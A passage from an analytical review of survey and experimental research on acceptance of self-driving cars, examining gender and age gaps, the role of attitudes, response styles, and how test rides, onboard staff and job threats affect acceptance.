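| Knowledge | 0.22 | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Perceived risk | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| College education | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.05 |

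The paper gives the correlation for perceived risk as −1.55, which is impossible, but −0.155 would fit the other results.

Image and benefit predicted acceptance clearly better than gender did. But gender was about as strongly related to acceptance as knowledge was, and more strongly related than perceived risk was. With the other predictors held fixed, gender also had a larger beta than trust.

Trust was not significant in either of Park and colleagues' reported models, although they write in their discussion that it became significant once they added the demographic traits. They measured trust in AI robots in general, which isn't the same as trusting a car to drive safely, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis, which ranked trust first. People who trusted the robots also tended to expect more benefit from them (a correlation of 0.48), so trust added little once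 the model included expected benefit.

### Why the order of entry matters

The attitudes, including the taxi question, accounted for 34.6% of the variance in acceptance. Park and colleagues then added gender, age, income and education, which raised the figure by 2.7 percentage points to 37.3%. This increase understates how much the demographic traits predict on their own, since gender alone accounts for about 5% of the variance (0.23 squared).

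If the researchers had entered the demographic traits first, those traits would have accounted for at least 5% and the attitudes would have added at most about 32 points, for the same total of 37.3%.

| Entered first | Explained by the first group | Added by the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 34.6% | 2.7 points |
| Demographic traits | At least 5% | At most 32 points |

The result depends on the order in which the predictors are entered, because demographic traits and attitudes explain some of the same variance. Men, for example, were more accepting partly because they had more favourable attitudes. The model attributes this shared variance to whichever set of predictors is entered first. Park and colleagues entered demographic traits last, which makes them look about half as important as they would if entered first, or less. Attitudes explain much more in either order.

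The taxi question also makes the attitudes look like stronger predictors. It asks how people would feel about self-driving taxis, while acceptance measures how they feel about self-driving cars, and someone who likes the cars will probably answer both fairly favourably. The published coefficients imply that leaving this question out would reduce the explained variance by about 6 to 8 percentage points, more than twice as much as leaving out all four demographic traits.

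On a scale from 1 to 11, acceptance of self-driving cars averaged 7.3, but it averaged 5.2 when people imagined driving a taxi for a living. That drop of about two points is twice the gap between men and women. Part of it may come from asking about taxis instead of cars in general, and Park and colleagues concede that the question should have mentioned losing one's job. Still, the drop suggests that a threat to someone's livelihood could matter more than their gender.

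### How much of the gender gap attitudes explain

In South Korea, the 1.00-point gap between men and women shrank to 0.61 points when attitudes to AI robots and the other demographic traits were held fixed. These attitudes may therefore explain up to about two fifths of the gap.

*Acceptance of self-driving cars among the university community* (Hőgye-Nagy, Kovács and Kurucz, 2023) reports a Hungarian survey of 1,273 people with driving licences, recruited mostly through two universities' Facebook pages and online teaching platforms. Their average age was 27, and 62% were men. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to try a self-driving car on a test drive, drive one in ordinary traffic, and buy one if money were no concern. The three ratings averaged 5.41 for men and 4.87 for women (d ≈ 0.36).

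The researchers also measured how useful people thought self-driving vehicles would be, how much they would help in particular situations, and two kinds of worry. Gender no longer had a significant direct effect when these attitudes and some general attitudes to technology were held fixed. Hőgye-Nagy and colleagues conclude that attitudes explain almost all of the gender difference.

"Almost all" may be slightly too strong. Even with 1,273 people, a remaining gap of about 0.15 points could easily miss statistical significance, and that is more than a quarter of the original gap. But these attitudes were distinct from acceptance. Their correlations with it were between 0.22 and 0.43 in absolute value, so someone could see the cars as useful and still not want to drive one, or worry about them and still want to try one.

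Men and women differed most in a group of worries that the researchers connect with public transport. These worries were also more closely related to acceptance among women than among men. They could therefore contribute to the gender gap both because they are more common among women and because they may deter women more.

The Korean and Hungarian results probably differ partly because attitudes to self-driving cars are more closely related to acceptance than attitudes to AI robots are. In the German survey by Hohenberger and colleagues, anxiety and pleasure explained between a third and two thirds of the gender gap, which falls between the Korean and Hungarian results. The share of the gap that attitudes explain depends on which attitudes researchers measure.

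Some beliefs concern the effects of driverless cars on society rather than on the respondent's own journeys. In *The Acceptance of Driverless Cars*, Mesch and Dodel (2023) analysed the answers of 2,470 employed Americans to a 2017 Pew Research Center survey. They measured support by combining four questions about enthusiasm, worry, and how safe people would feel sharing the road with driverless cars and lorries. Respondents also said which social effects they thought likely, such as more independence for elderly and disabled people, less traffic in cities, or job losses among drivers.

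Support was strongly related to the social effects people expected. Women, older people and people with consistently conservative views were less supportive. Because the sample excluded anyone without a job, it contained few of the retired people who might gain most from self-driving cars.

What people expect self-driving cars to do for society is a more informative predictor of acceptance than many ratings of usefulness, because it is less similar to acceptance itself. Someone can believe that self-driving cars would help disabled people and still feel unsafe sharing a road with the cars.

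Political ideology is even less similar to acceptance itself, and it may influence what people believe about the cars. Mesch and Dodel cite a study by Dixon and co-authors in which liberals were more supportive than conservatives, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's broader worldviews. As with gender, ideology may still matter, because worldviews may be the reason liberals and conservatives disagree about the cars.

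### One factor behind 41 questions

The main objection to these psychological models is that their predictors may not be separate beliefs. De Winter and Nordhoff found that one score, which they call a general acceptance factor, accounted for 55% of the variance in the 41 L3Pilot answers it was based on. No other factor accounted for more than 4%.

If the 41 answers had been unrelated, each factor would have accounted for about 2.4% (1/41). A share of 55% would result if every pair of answers had a correlation of about 0.53. A person who expected the car to be fun therefore also tended to expect it to be safe, easy to use and popular with friends.

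De Winter and Nordhoff sorted the questions into six sensible groups, such as trust, enjoyment and intention. But people's scores for these groups were closely related, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.82. The researchers question whether the many studies of separate components of acceptance add much.

Researchers still add new components to their models. Liao and colleagues surveyed 412 people in China about "psychological empowerment", which they divided into cognitive, emotional and behavioural parts. The behavioural part affected acceptance about twice as strongly as the cognitive part and three times as strongly as the emotional part. They define the behavioural part in terms of capability, control and tangible benefits, which sounds much like usefulness and ease.

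The size of the general factor also depends on which questions researchers include. In the earlier shuttle survey, it accounted for only 19.6% of the variance in answers to 58 questions. In the L3Pilot analysis, de Winter and Nordhoff left out four statements about worries, such as concern that a malfunction might cause an accident, because these were only weakly related to the rest. The four statements would have formed a separate factor if they had been included.

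De Winter and Nordhoff suspect that this separate factor reflects how people respond to negative wording, rather than a distinction between perceived risk and general acceptance. People who tend to agree with any statement give higher ratings to both worries and favourable statements, which could hide a real tendency for worried people to be less accepting. A similar effect may explain why perceived risk and perceived benefit were hardly related (−0.09) in South Korea.

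### Careless answers and near-synonyms

A habit of agreeing could also create much of the general factor. If some people rush through a questionnaire ticking "agree" for every question and others tick "neutral" for every question, answers to all the questions will be correlated, whatever people think of the cars.

De Winter and Nordhoff tested this by comparing people who finished in under 10 minutes with people who took more than 20. The general factor accounted for 60.0% of the variance among the fast respondents and 48.6% among the slow ones. They conclude that response style explains at least part of the factor. Some fast respondents may have had firm opinions, which would also make their answers more consistent, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the factor comes from carelessness.

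The factor is still large among people who spent more than 20 minutes on the survey. Its 48.6% share corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.47 between two answers. Carelessness alone could produce this only if nearly half of them gave the same answer to every question. That seems unlikely for people who took that long, though a milder tendency to agree could affect careful respondents too.

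De Winter and Nordhoff also suggest that respondents may have found it hard to distinguish usefulness from ease or enjoyment because Level 3 cars were not yet on the road. In a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies of other technologies, the correlations between the UTAUT beliefs were only 0.28 to 0.60. If unfamiliarity explains the difference, people's beliefs should become more distinct as they become familiar with the cars.

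Even if the general factor is a real attitude, it causes a problem for models that predict intention from beliefs. Usefulness and intention are almost indistinguishable in Saravanos's data, with an estimated correlation of 0.966 after allowing for measurement error.

Based on the published reliability figures, two questions about intention typically correlate at about 0.60, while a question about intention and a question about usefulness typically correlate at about 0.62. People's answers about whether a Level 3 car would be useful in their daily lives therefore predict their answer to a question about intention about as well as their answer to another question about intention does.

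It is therefore unsurprising that the model accounted for 82.7% of the variance. By the same calculation, usefulness alone would account for about 74% and social influence alone for about 69%. These shares overlap so much that the betas of 0.382 and 0.331 are weak evidence of which belief matters more. As with the demographic traits in South Korea, each predictor looks much weaker when the model already includes the others. Nordhoff and colleagues list enjoyment first among the main predictors in their European data, but Saravanos found that usefulness and social influence had stronger effects than enjoyment. Saravanos also advises caution about small differences between these coefficients.

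Some predictors are measured with statements that could just as well measure acceptance. Saravanos counts "I would recommend a conditionally automated car to others" as social influence, although it measures the respondent's own opinion. It was almost as closely related to intention (0.77) as to the social influence score it belonged to (0.83). *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* counts a very similar statement as trust, along with statements that using a self-driving car would be a good idea and that the respondent feels positive about the cars.

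This makes it hard to say whether trust or usefulness is the best predictor. Researchers would learn more from measures that are less like the outcome, such as trust in technology companies. Trust in these companies is clearly different from trust in self-driving cars, but the two were strongly related in the study of young adults, where people with high trust in the cars trusted technology companies more than people with low trust did (d = 0.91).

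### Demographic traits and attitudes in one chain

Demographic traits may affect acceptance of self-driving cars by shaping attitudes, so treating traits and attitudes as competing predictors is misleading. For example, gender may affect how much people worry about the cars, and that worry may affect their willingness to ride in one.

In a chain like this, the attitude will always predict acceptance better than the demographic trait does. If a trait affects acceptance only through one attitude, and the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between the trait and acceptance is the product of the two links:

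r(trait, acceptance) = r(trait, attitude) × r(attitude, acceptance)

Suppose gender affects willingness only through worry. If the correlation, ignoring signs, is 0.25 between gender and worry and 0.80 between worry and willingness, then it is 0.20 between gender and willingness. Worry accounts for 64% of the variance in willingness and gender for only 4%, even though gender affects worry. The finding that attitudes predict acceptance better than gender does is therefore not evidence that gender doesn't matter.

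Gender accounts for about 6% of the variance in worry in this example (0.25 squared), so most differences in worry have other causes. A company that assumed all women were worried would misjudge many of them.

The strength of the evidence differs between the two links. Attitudes toward self-driving cars cannot change a person's age or gender, so they cannot be the cause of any relationship with either. The relationship could still come from something else, such as how researchers recruited the sample. The direction is less clear for education and income, because an interest in technology might lead someone to study engineering and earn more.

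Whether attitudes affect acceptance is less certain. As in the German survey on anxiety and pleasure, people reported their beliefs and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so even a very high correlation cannot show which came first or whether enthusiasm for technology increased both. To test whether beliefs affect acceptance, researchers have to change what people believe and see whether their acceptance changes too.

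## Experiments, test rides and first-hand experience

Researchers can't randomly assign age or gender, but they can randomly choose who watches a simulated ride, reads about job losses or is asked to imagine a bus without staff. If the gap in acceptance between older and younger people shrinks after both groups have had the same ride, some of the gap probably came from not knowing what a ride is like.

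Researchers in Germany, Florida and Spain have each measured reactions to a simulated ride, but only the German team chose at random who would take one.

| Study | People | Who took the ride | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, *Creating inclusive mobility systems* | 799 residents | A random half | People who saw a still picture | Intention to use, rated from 1 to 7 |
| Florida driving simulator | 101 drivers | Everyone | Their own earlier answers | 28 statements, rated from 0 to 100 |
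| Spain, Tapia and colleagues | 58 drivers | Everyone | Their own earlier answers | Emotional tone of chosen words |

All three teams measured opinions soon after the ride and did not report asking again later, so the results don't show how long any change lasted.

### A three-minute ride and the age gap

The German researchers used an online panel with roughly the national mix of ages, genders and education. Everyone read the same short description of a fully autonomous car. Half then watched a three-minute simulation from inside the car as it passed a construction site, merged into another lane and left a motorway to avoid a traffic jam. The other half saw only a picture of the car's display.

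Among people of average age, those who had watched the ride scored 0.59 points higher on intention to use a self-driving car than those who had not (d ≈ 0.29). The ride made more difference to older people. Based on the published coefficients, the increase was about 0.87 points for people one standard deviation older than average and 0.31 for people one standard deviation younger.

Intention fell by 0.32 points with each standard deviation of age among people who saw only the picture, but by only 0.04 among those who watched the ride. The three-minute video therefore seems to have removed almost the whole age gap.

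That conclusion rests on an uncertain estimate. The ride reduced the age slope by 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.55, so the true reduction could be close to zero or large enough to reverse the age gap. Even if the true reduction is 0.28, a second experiment of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

The two groups may also no longer have been comparable. People who watched the ride had to answer three questions about it, and the researchers removed anyone who got one wrong. People who saw the picture took no such test. If inattentive people also liked self-driving cars less, removing them from only one group would make the ride look more persuasive than it was. The test would also distort the age result if it removed different kinds of people among older participants than among younger ones.

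The ride did not clearly change the education gap. The estimate is −0.12, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.31, so a fairly large change in either direction remains possible. The researchers did not test whether the ride changed the gender gap.

### Optional information moved groups in opposite directions

The same experiment also varied the car's design. Half of the participants, again chosen at random, learned that they could switch off spoken directions or explanations of the car's decisions. The researchers expected this to give people a sense of control and to appeal most to older and less educated people. The option did appeal most to less educated people, but age did not have the predicted effect.

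The table shows the gaps among people who saw the picture instead of the ride. The second row is based on the assumption that the researchers used their software's default coding for ordered categories, which fits the published margins of error.

| Gap in intention, in points | Without customisation | With customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Per standard deviation of age | −0.32 | −0.60 |
| University graduates compared with the least educated group | 1.26 | 0.49 |

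Customisation had almost no effect overall (−0.08) because it raised intention among younger and less educated people and lowered it among older people and graduates. The education gap shrank by about three fifths, but more because graduates became less willing than because less educated people became more willing. A company that looked only at the gap could therefore overestimate how much customisation had broadened the cars' appeal.

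The age gap was nearly twice as large in the group given the customisation buttons, although a few buttons can hardly have changed how familiar anyone was with self-driving cars. Unfamiliarity is therefore at most part of the explanation. The researchers suggest that being given a choice made older people doubt the car's safety, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The buttons may not have been the cause. People in the customisation group also rated how helpful the feature would be, and that question may have affected their later answers.

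### Before and after, without a comparison group

In Florida, drivers spent 10 minutes in a simulator, a full car cab surrounded by screens, as it drove itself through virtual suburbs. Their intention scores, which also covered trust and feeling safe, rose by 2.0 points among drivers aged 18 to 39, 4.7 among those aged 40 to 64 and 2.6 among those 65 and over. These changes were small relative to the standard deviation of about 14 points.

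Scores rose significantly among the 50 older drivers but not among the 34 younger ones. When the researchers compared the changes directly, the age groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), so the figures do not support their conclusion that older drivers changed the most. The older drivers also had the highest scores before the drive, so in this sample they did not start out more reluctant than the younger drivers.

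The gender result is stronger. Women's intention rose by 5.0 points (d ≈ 0.36) while men's stayed the same, a significant difference (p = 0.005). Women started 2.2 points behind men and finished 2.8 points ahead, though neither gap was significant. The drivers were an unusual group, since 70% had at least a bachelor's degree and the average intention score was already about 70 out of 100.

In Spain, Tapia and colleagues tried to detect feelings that people might not report. Before and after the ride, drivers picked the words they associated with "autonomous vehicle" from a list of 34. Earlier research had rated each word for pleasantness and emotional intensity. After the ride, people chose calmer words, by about a third of a standard deviation of the individual changes, but not clearly more pleasant ones (p = 0.099). Calmer words don't necessarily show greater acceptance, because people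 might also choose them if they had come to find the cars dull.

These changes did not differ significantly by age or gender. With so few drivers, though, the team had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the changes in men and women only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Young men were more relaxed than the others after the ride, rating their urge to take the controls at 1.4 out of 10, while women and older men averaged about 5.

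### Rides in real traffic

*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 people in Guangzhou who took their first ride in a driverless taxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. The trip covered 15 kilometres of city streets in about 40 minutes. Trust rose by 0.74 points on a 7-point scale. Willingness to use or pay for the service rose by 0.69 points among men but did not clearly change among women, and the difference between men and women was significant (p = 0.02).

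This is the opposite of the Florida result, and neither study is strong enough to justify discounting the other. The Guangzhou sample included only ten women, and nobody was older than 36. Two experimenters also sat in the car, so the passengers did not experience being alone in a robotaxi.

A larger study took place in Scotland on a full-sized automated bus that travelled at up to 80 km/h on a 22-kilometre route. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a second member of staff looked after passengers. For *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers’ Views*, Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues surveyed 490 passengers in 2023, just after their ride. About 62% said the technology was better than they had expected. Women were an estimated 26 percentage points more likely to say so, with several other answers held fixed.

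Yet only 31% of women would have been comfortable with no staff on board, compared with 43% of men. Fonzone and colleagues cite a similar result from a Spanish shuttle trial with 1,062 people, in which women were more satisfied than men but more hesitant to ride without staff. They also cite a trial in Finland, Estonia, Norway and Poland in which women rated the experience more highly than men did. The researchers in that trial suggested that men had expected more, particularly more speed.

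About 83% of the Scottish passengers were riding to try the technology, and two thirds were men. They reported their earlier expectations from memory, after the ride. In a survey before the service began, 20% of bus users were willing to use a bus without staff, compared with 36% of the passengers surveyed after riding. But the two surveys covered different people, and the passengers had chosen to ride an automated bus, so the ride may explain only part of the difference.

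A shuttle trial in North Carolina has the same weakness. The US Department of Transportation (2026) reports that the share of respondents who strongly agreed that automated vehicles were safe rose from 14% before riding to 35% afterwards. The shuttle carried 1,718 passengers, but the survey had only 204 usable responses, and passengers who liked the ride may have been more likely to respond.

Trials with only one age group cannot test for an age gap. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, older adults became more trusting and less suspicious after a 90-minute ride, but the trial had no younger passengers, who might have changed just as much.

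### Does unfamiliarity explain the gaps?

If women and older people are warier because they know less about the cars, the same ride should change their views more than other people's, and the gap between groups should stay smaller afterwards. The best support for this on age is the barely significant German result. The evidence on gender from Florida and Guangzhou points in opposite directions. No team followed people long enough to test whether a smaller gap lasts.

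Even if the gender gap shrinks after a ride, experience of automation may not be the reason. People who have just used a university's simulator may feel obliged to praise it. This would raise scores in general, but it would narrow the gender gap only if women felt the pressure more than men. The German researchers could have reduced the problem by showing the comparison group an equally long video of a car with a human driver, so that both groups watched a pleasant trip but only one learned about automation.

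Scores can also move towards the average without any ride. If researchers question the most sceptical fifth of a sample again a week later, some of them will score higher because a bad mood or a misread question had lowered their first score. This is a serious problem when researchers select people for their scepticism, but a much smaller one when they compare men with women, because such accidents raise some scores in each group and lower others. It is therefore unlikely to explain why women in Florida changed more than men.

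Comparing men and women who ride regularly is a more direct test of whether unfamiliarity explains the gender gap, since people who use the service every week already know it well. However, people who dislike their first ride seldom become regular riders, so the women who remain may be unusually keen. The gap could then disappear among regular riders even if riding changed nobody's mind. Finding a gap among them would therefore be stronger evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation than finding no gap would be for it.

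There is a little evidence of a gender gap among riders. Fonzone and colleagues cite a Swedish study of shuttle users by Chee and co-authors, in which men trusted the service's safety more than women did and were more willing to keep using it. The American survey included about 600 people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, enough to look for a difference in comfort between men and women. If seven in ten of these riders were men, the margin of error for that difference would be about 8 percentage points either way. Separating people who had ridden once from regular riders would widen the margin.

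Living near a trial is a weaker form of exposure. Aasvik, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2024), in *How Testing Impacts Willingness to Use and Share Autonomous Shuttles with Strangers*, collected 922 survey responses in the Norwegian town of Ski at the start of a shuttle trial and 608 at the end. Women and older people had less trust in the shuttles and were less optimistic about technology, and people with these attitudes had less intention of riding without a steward. The shuttle carried only 573 passengers during the trial, averaged 12 km/h and needed about five switches to manual control on each circuit. Seeing it would have made residents familiar with an immature technology, which might justify their doubts instead of removing them.

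A better test would offer free robotaxi rides to a random half of a sample of people who had never taken one. Researchers would survey both halves several months later, including people who never used the offer, because excluding them would again skew the results toward keen volunteers. If the gender gap in acceptance were smaller in the half offered rides, experience would be the likely reason.

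### Staff on board

About 80% of the Scottish passengers would definitely or probably use the bus with a safety driver but no second member of staff. That fell to 46% with a member of staff but no safety driver, and to 36% with no staff on board. Most of the drop came from losing someone who could take over the driving, rather than human company.

*User Experience and Analysis of an Autonomous Shuttle Service* (Andersson, Ayala and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 891 public transport users in Philadelphia. Two thirds said they would ride a driverless bus with an employee on board who could take over, but only 13% would ride without one.

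In the European interviews, the gender gap also widened as human supervision decreased. Fonzone and colleagues suggest that women may worry less about the driving than about having nobody to step in if another passenger behaves badly. This fits the responses from the Scottish bus, where 95% of men and 96% of women agreed that it drove safely. It also fits the finding by Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues (2025) that women preferred discreet, non-confrontational security features in shared automated shuttles more strongly than men did.

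But 60% of women and 73% of men were comfortable with the bus driving itself in the dark, a gap about as large as the one for a bus without staff. Fewer people answered this question, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.51, but its test statistic of 1.95 corresponds to 0.051. Darkness could make people worry about either the driving or the other passengers. Researchers could separate these worries by randomly assigning people to read about a bus with a guard who cannot drive or one with a remote driver who cannot see the cabin.

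### The trip and the job at stake

In the Ski trial, women and older people thought it more important to be able to keep their distance from other passengers. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have exaggerated this concern. Even so, a shared shuttle could produce a wider age or gender gap in acceptance than a robotaxi that carries one person at a time.

Researchers have paid less attention to how the gaps vary with the type of trip. Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, asked people in Wuhan to rank a robotaxi, a taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and a private car for ten trips of 4 to 18 kilometres, using prices and travel times from real services. But they counted how often each person chose the robotaxi across all ten trips, so their analysis cannot show whether men and women differed more on some trips than on others.

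Their survey also shows how easily researchers can miss people whose jobs are at risk. Only about 20% of the ride-hailing drivers they approached took part, compared with about 50% of other people, because the drivers saw robotaxis as competitors. If a tenth of the people approached were drivers, drivers would make up about 4% of respondents. If most of those drivers were men, their low participation would make men look keener on robotaxis than they are.

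In South Korea, people were less favourable when they imagined driving a taxi for a living, but that question did not randomly vary whose job was at risk. *When Innovation Meets Resistance* (Bai, 2024) registers an experiment in Wuhan that comes closer. The plan was to give 1,200 people one of four randomly chosen short texts: one on lower fares and round-the-clock service, one on taxi drivers losing their jobs, one on both, and one on unrelated science. Everyone would then receive a voucher for a free robotaxi ride, and the researchers would track the voucher and three months of app use. The registration contains no results.

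Because everyone gets the voucher, this design can show the effect of the information but not of the ride. It tests whether customers care about other people's jobs, not how drivers react to losing their own. With 300 people per text, the researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in voucher use. The information's effects on men and women would have to differ by about 21 points for them to detect the difference.
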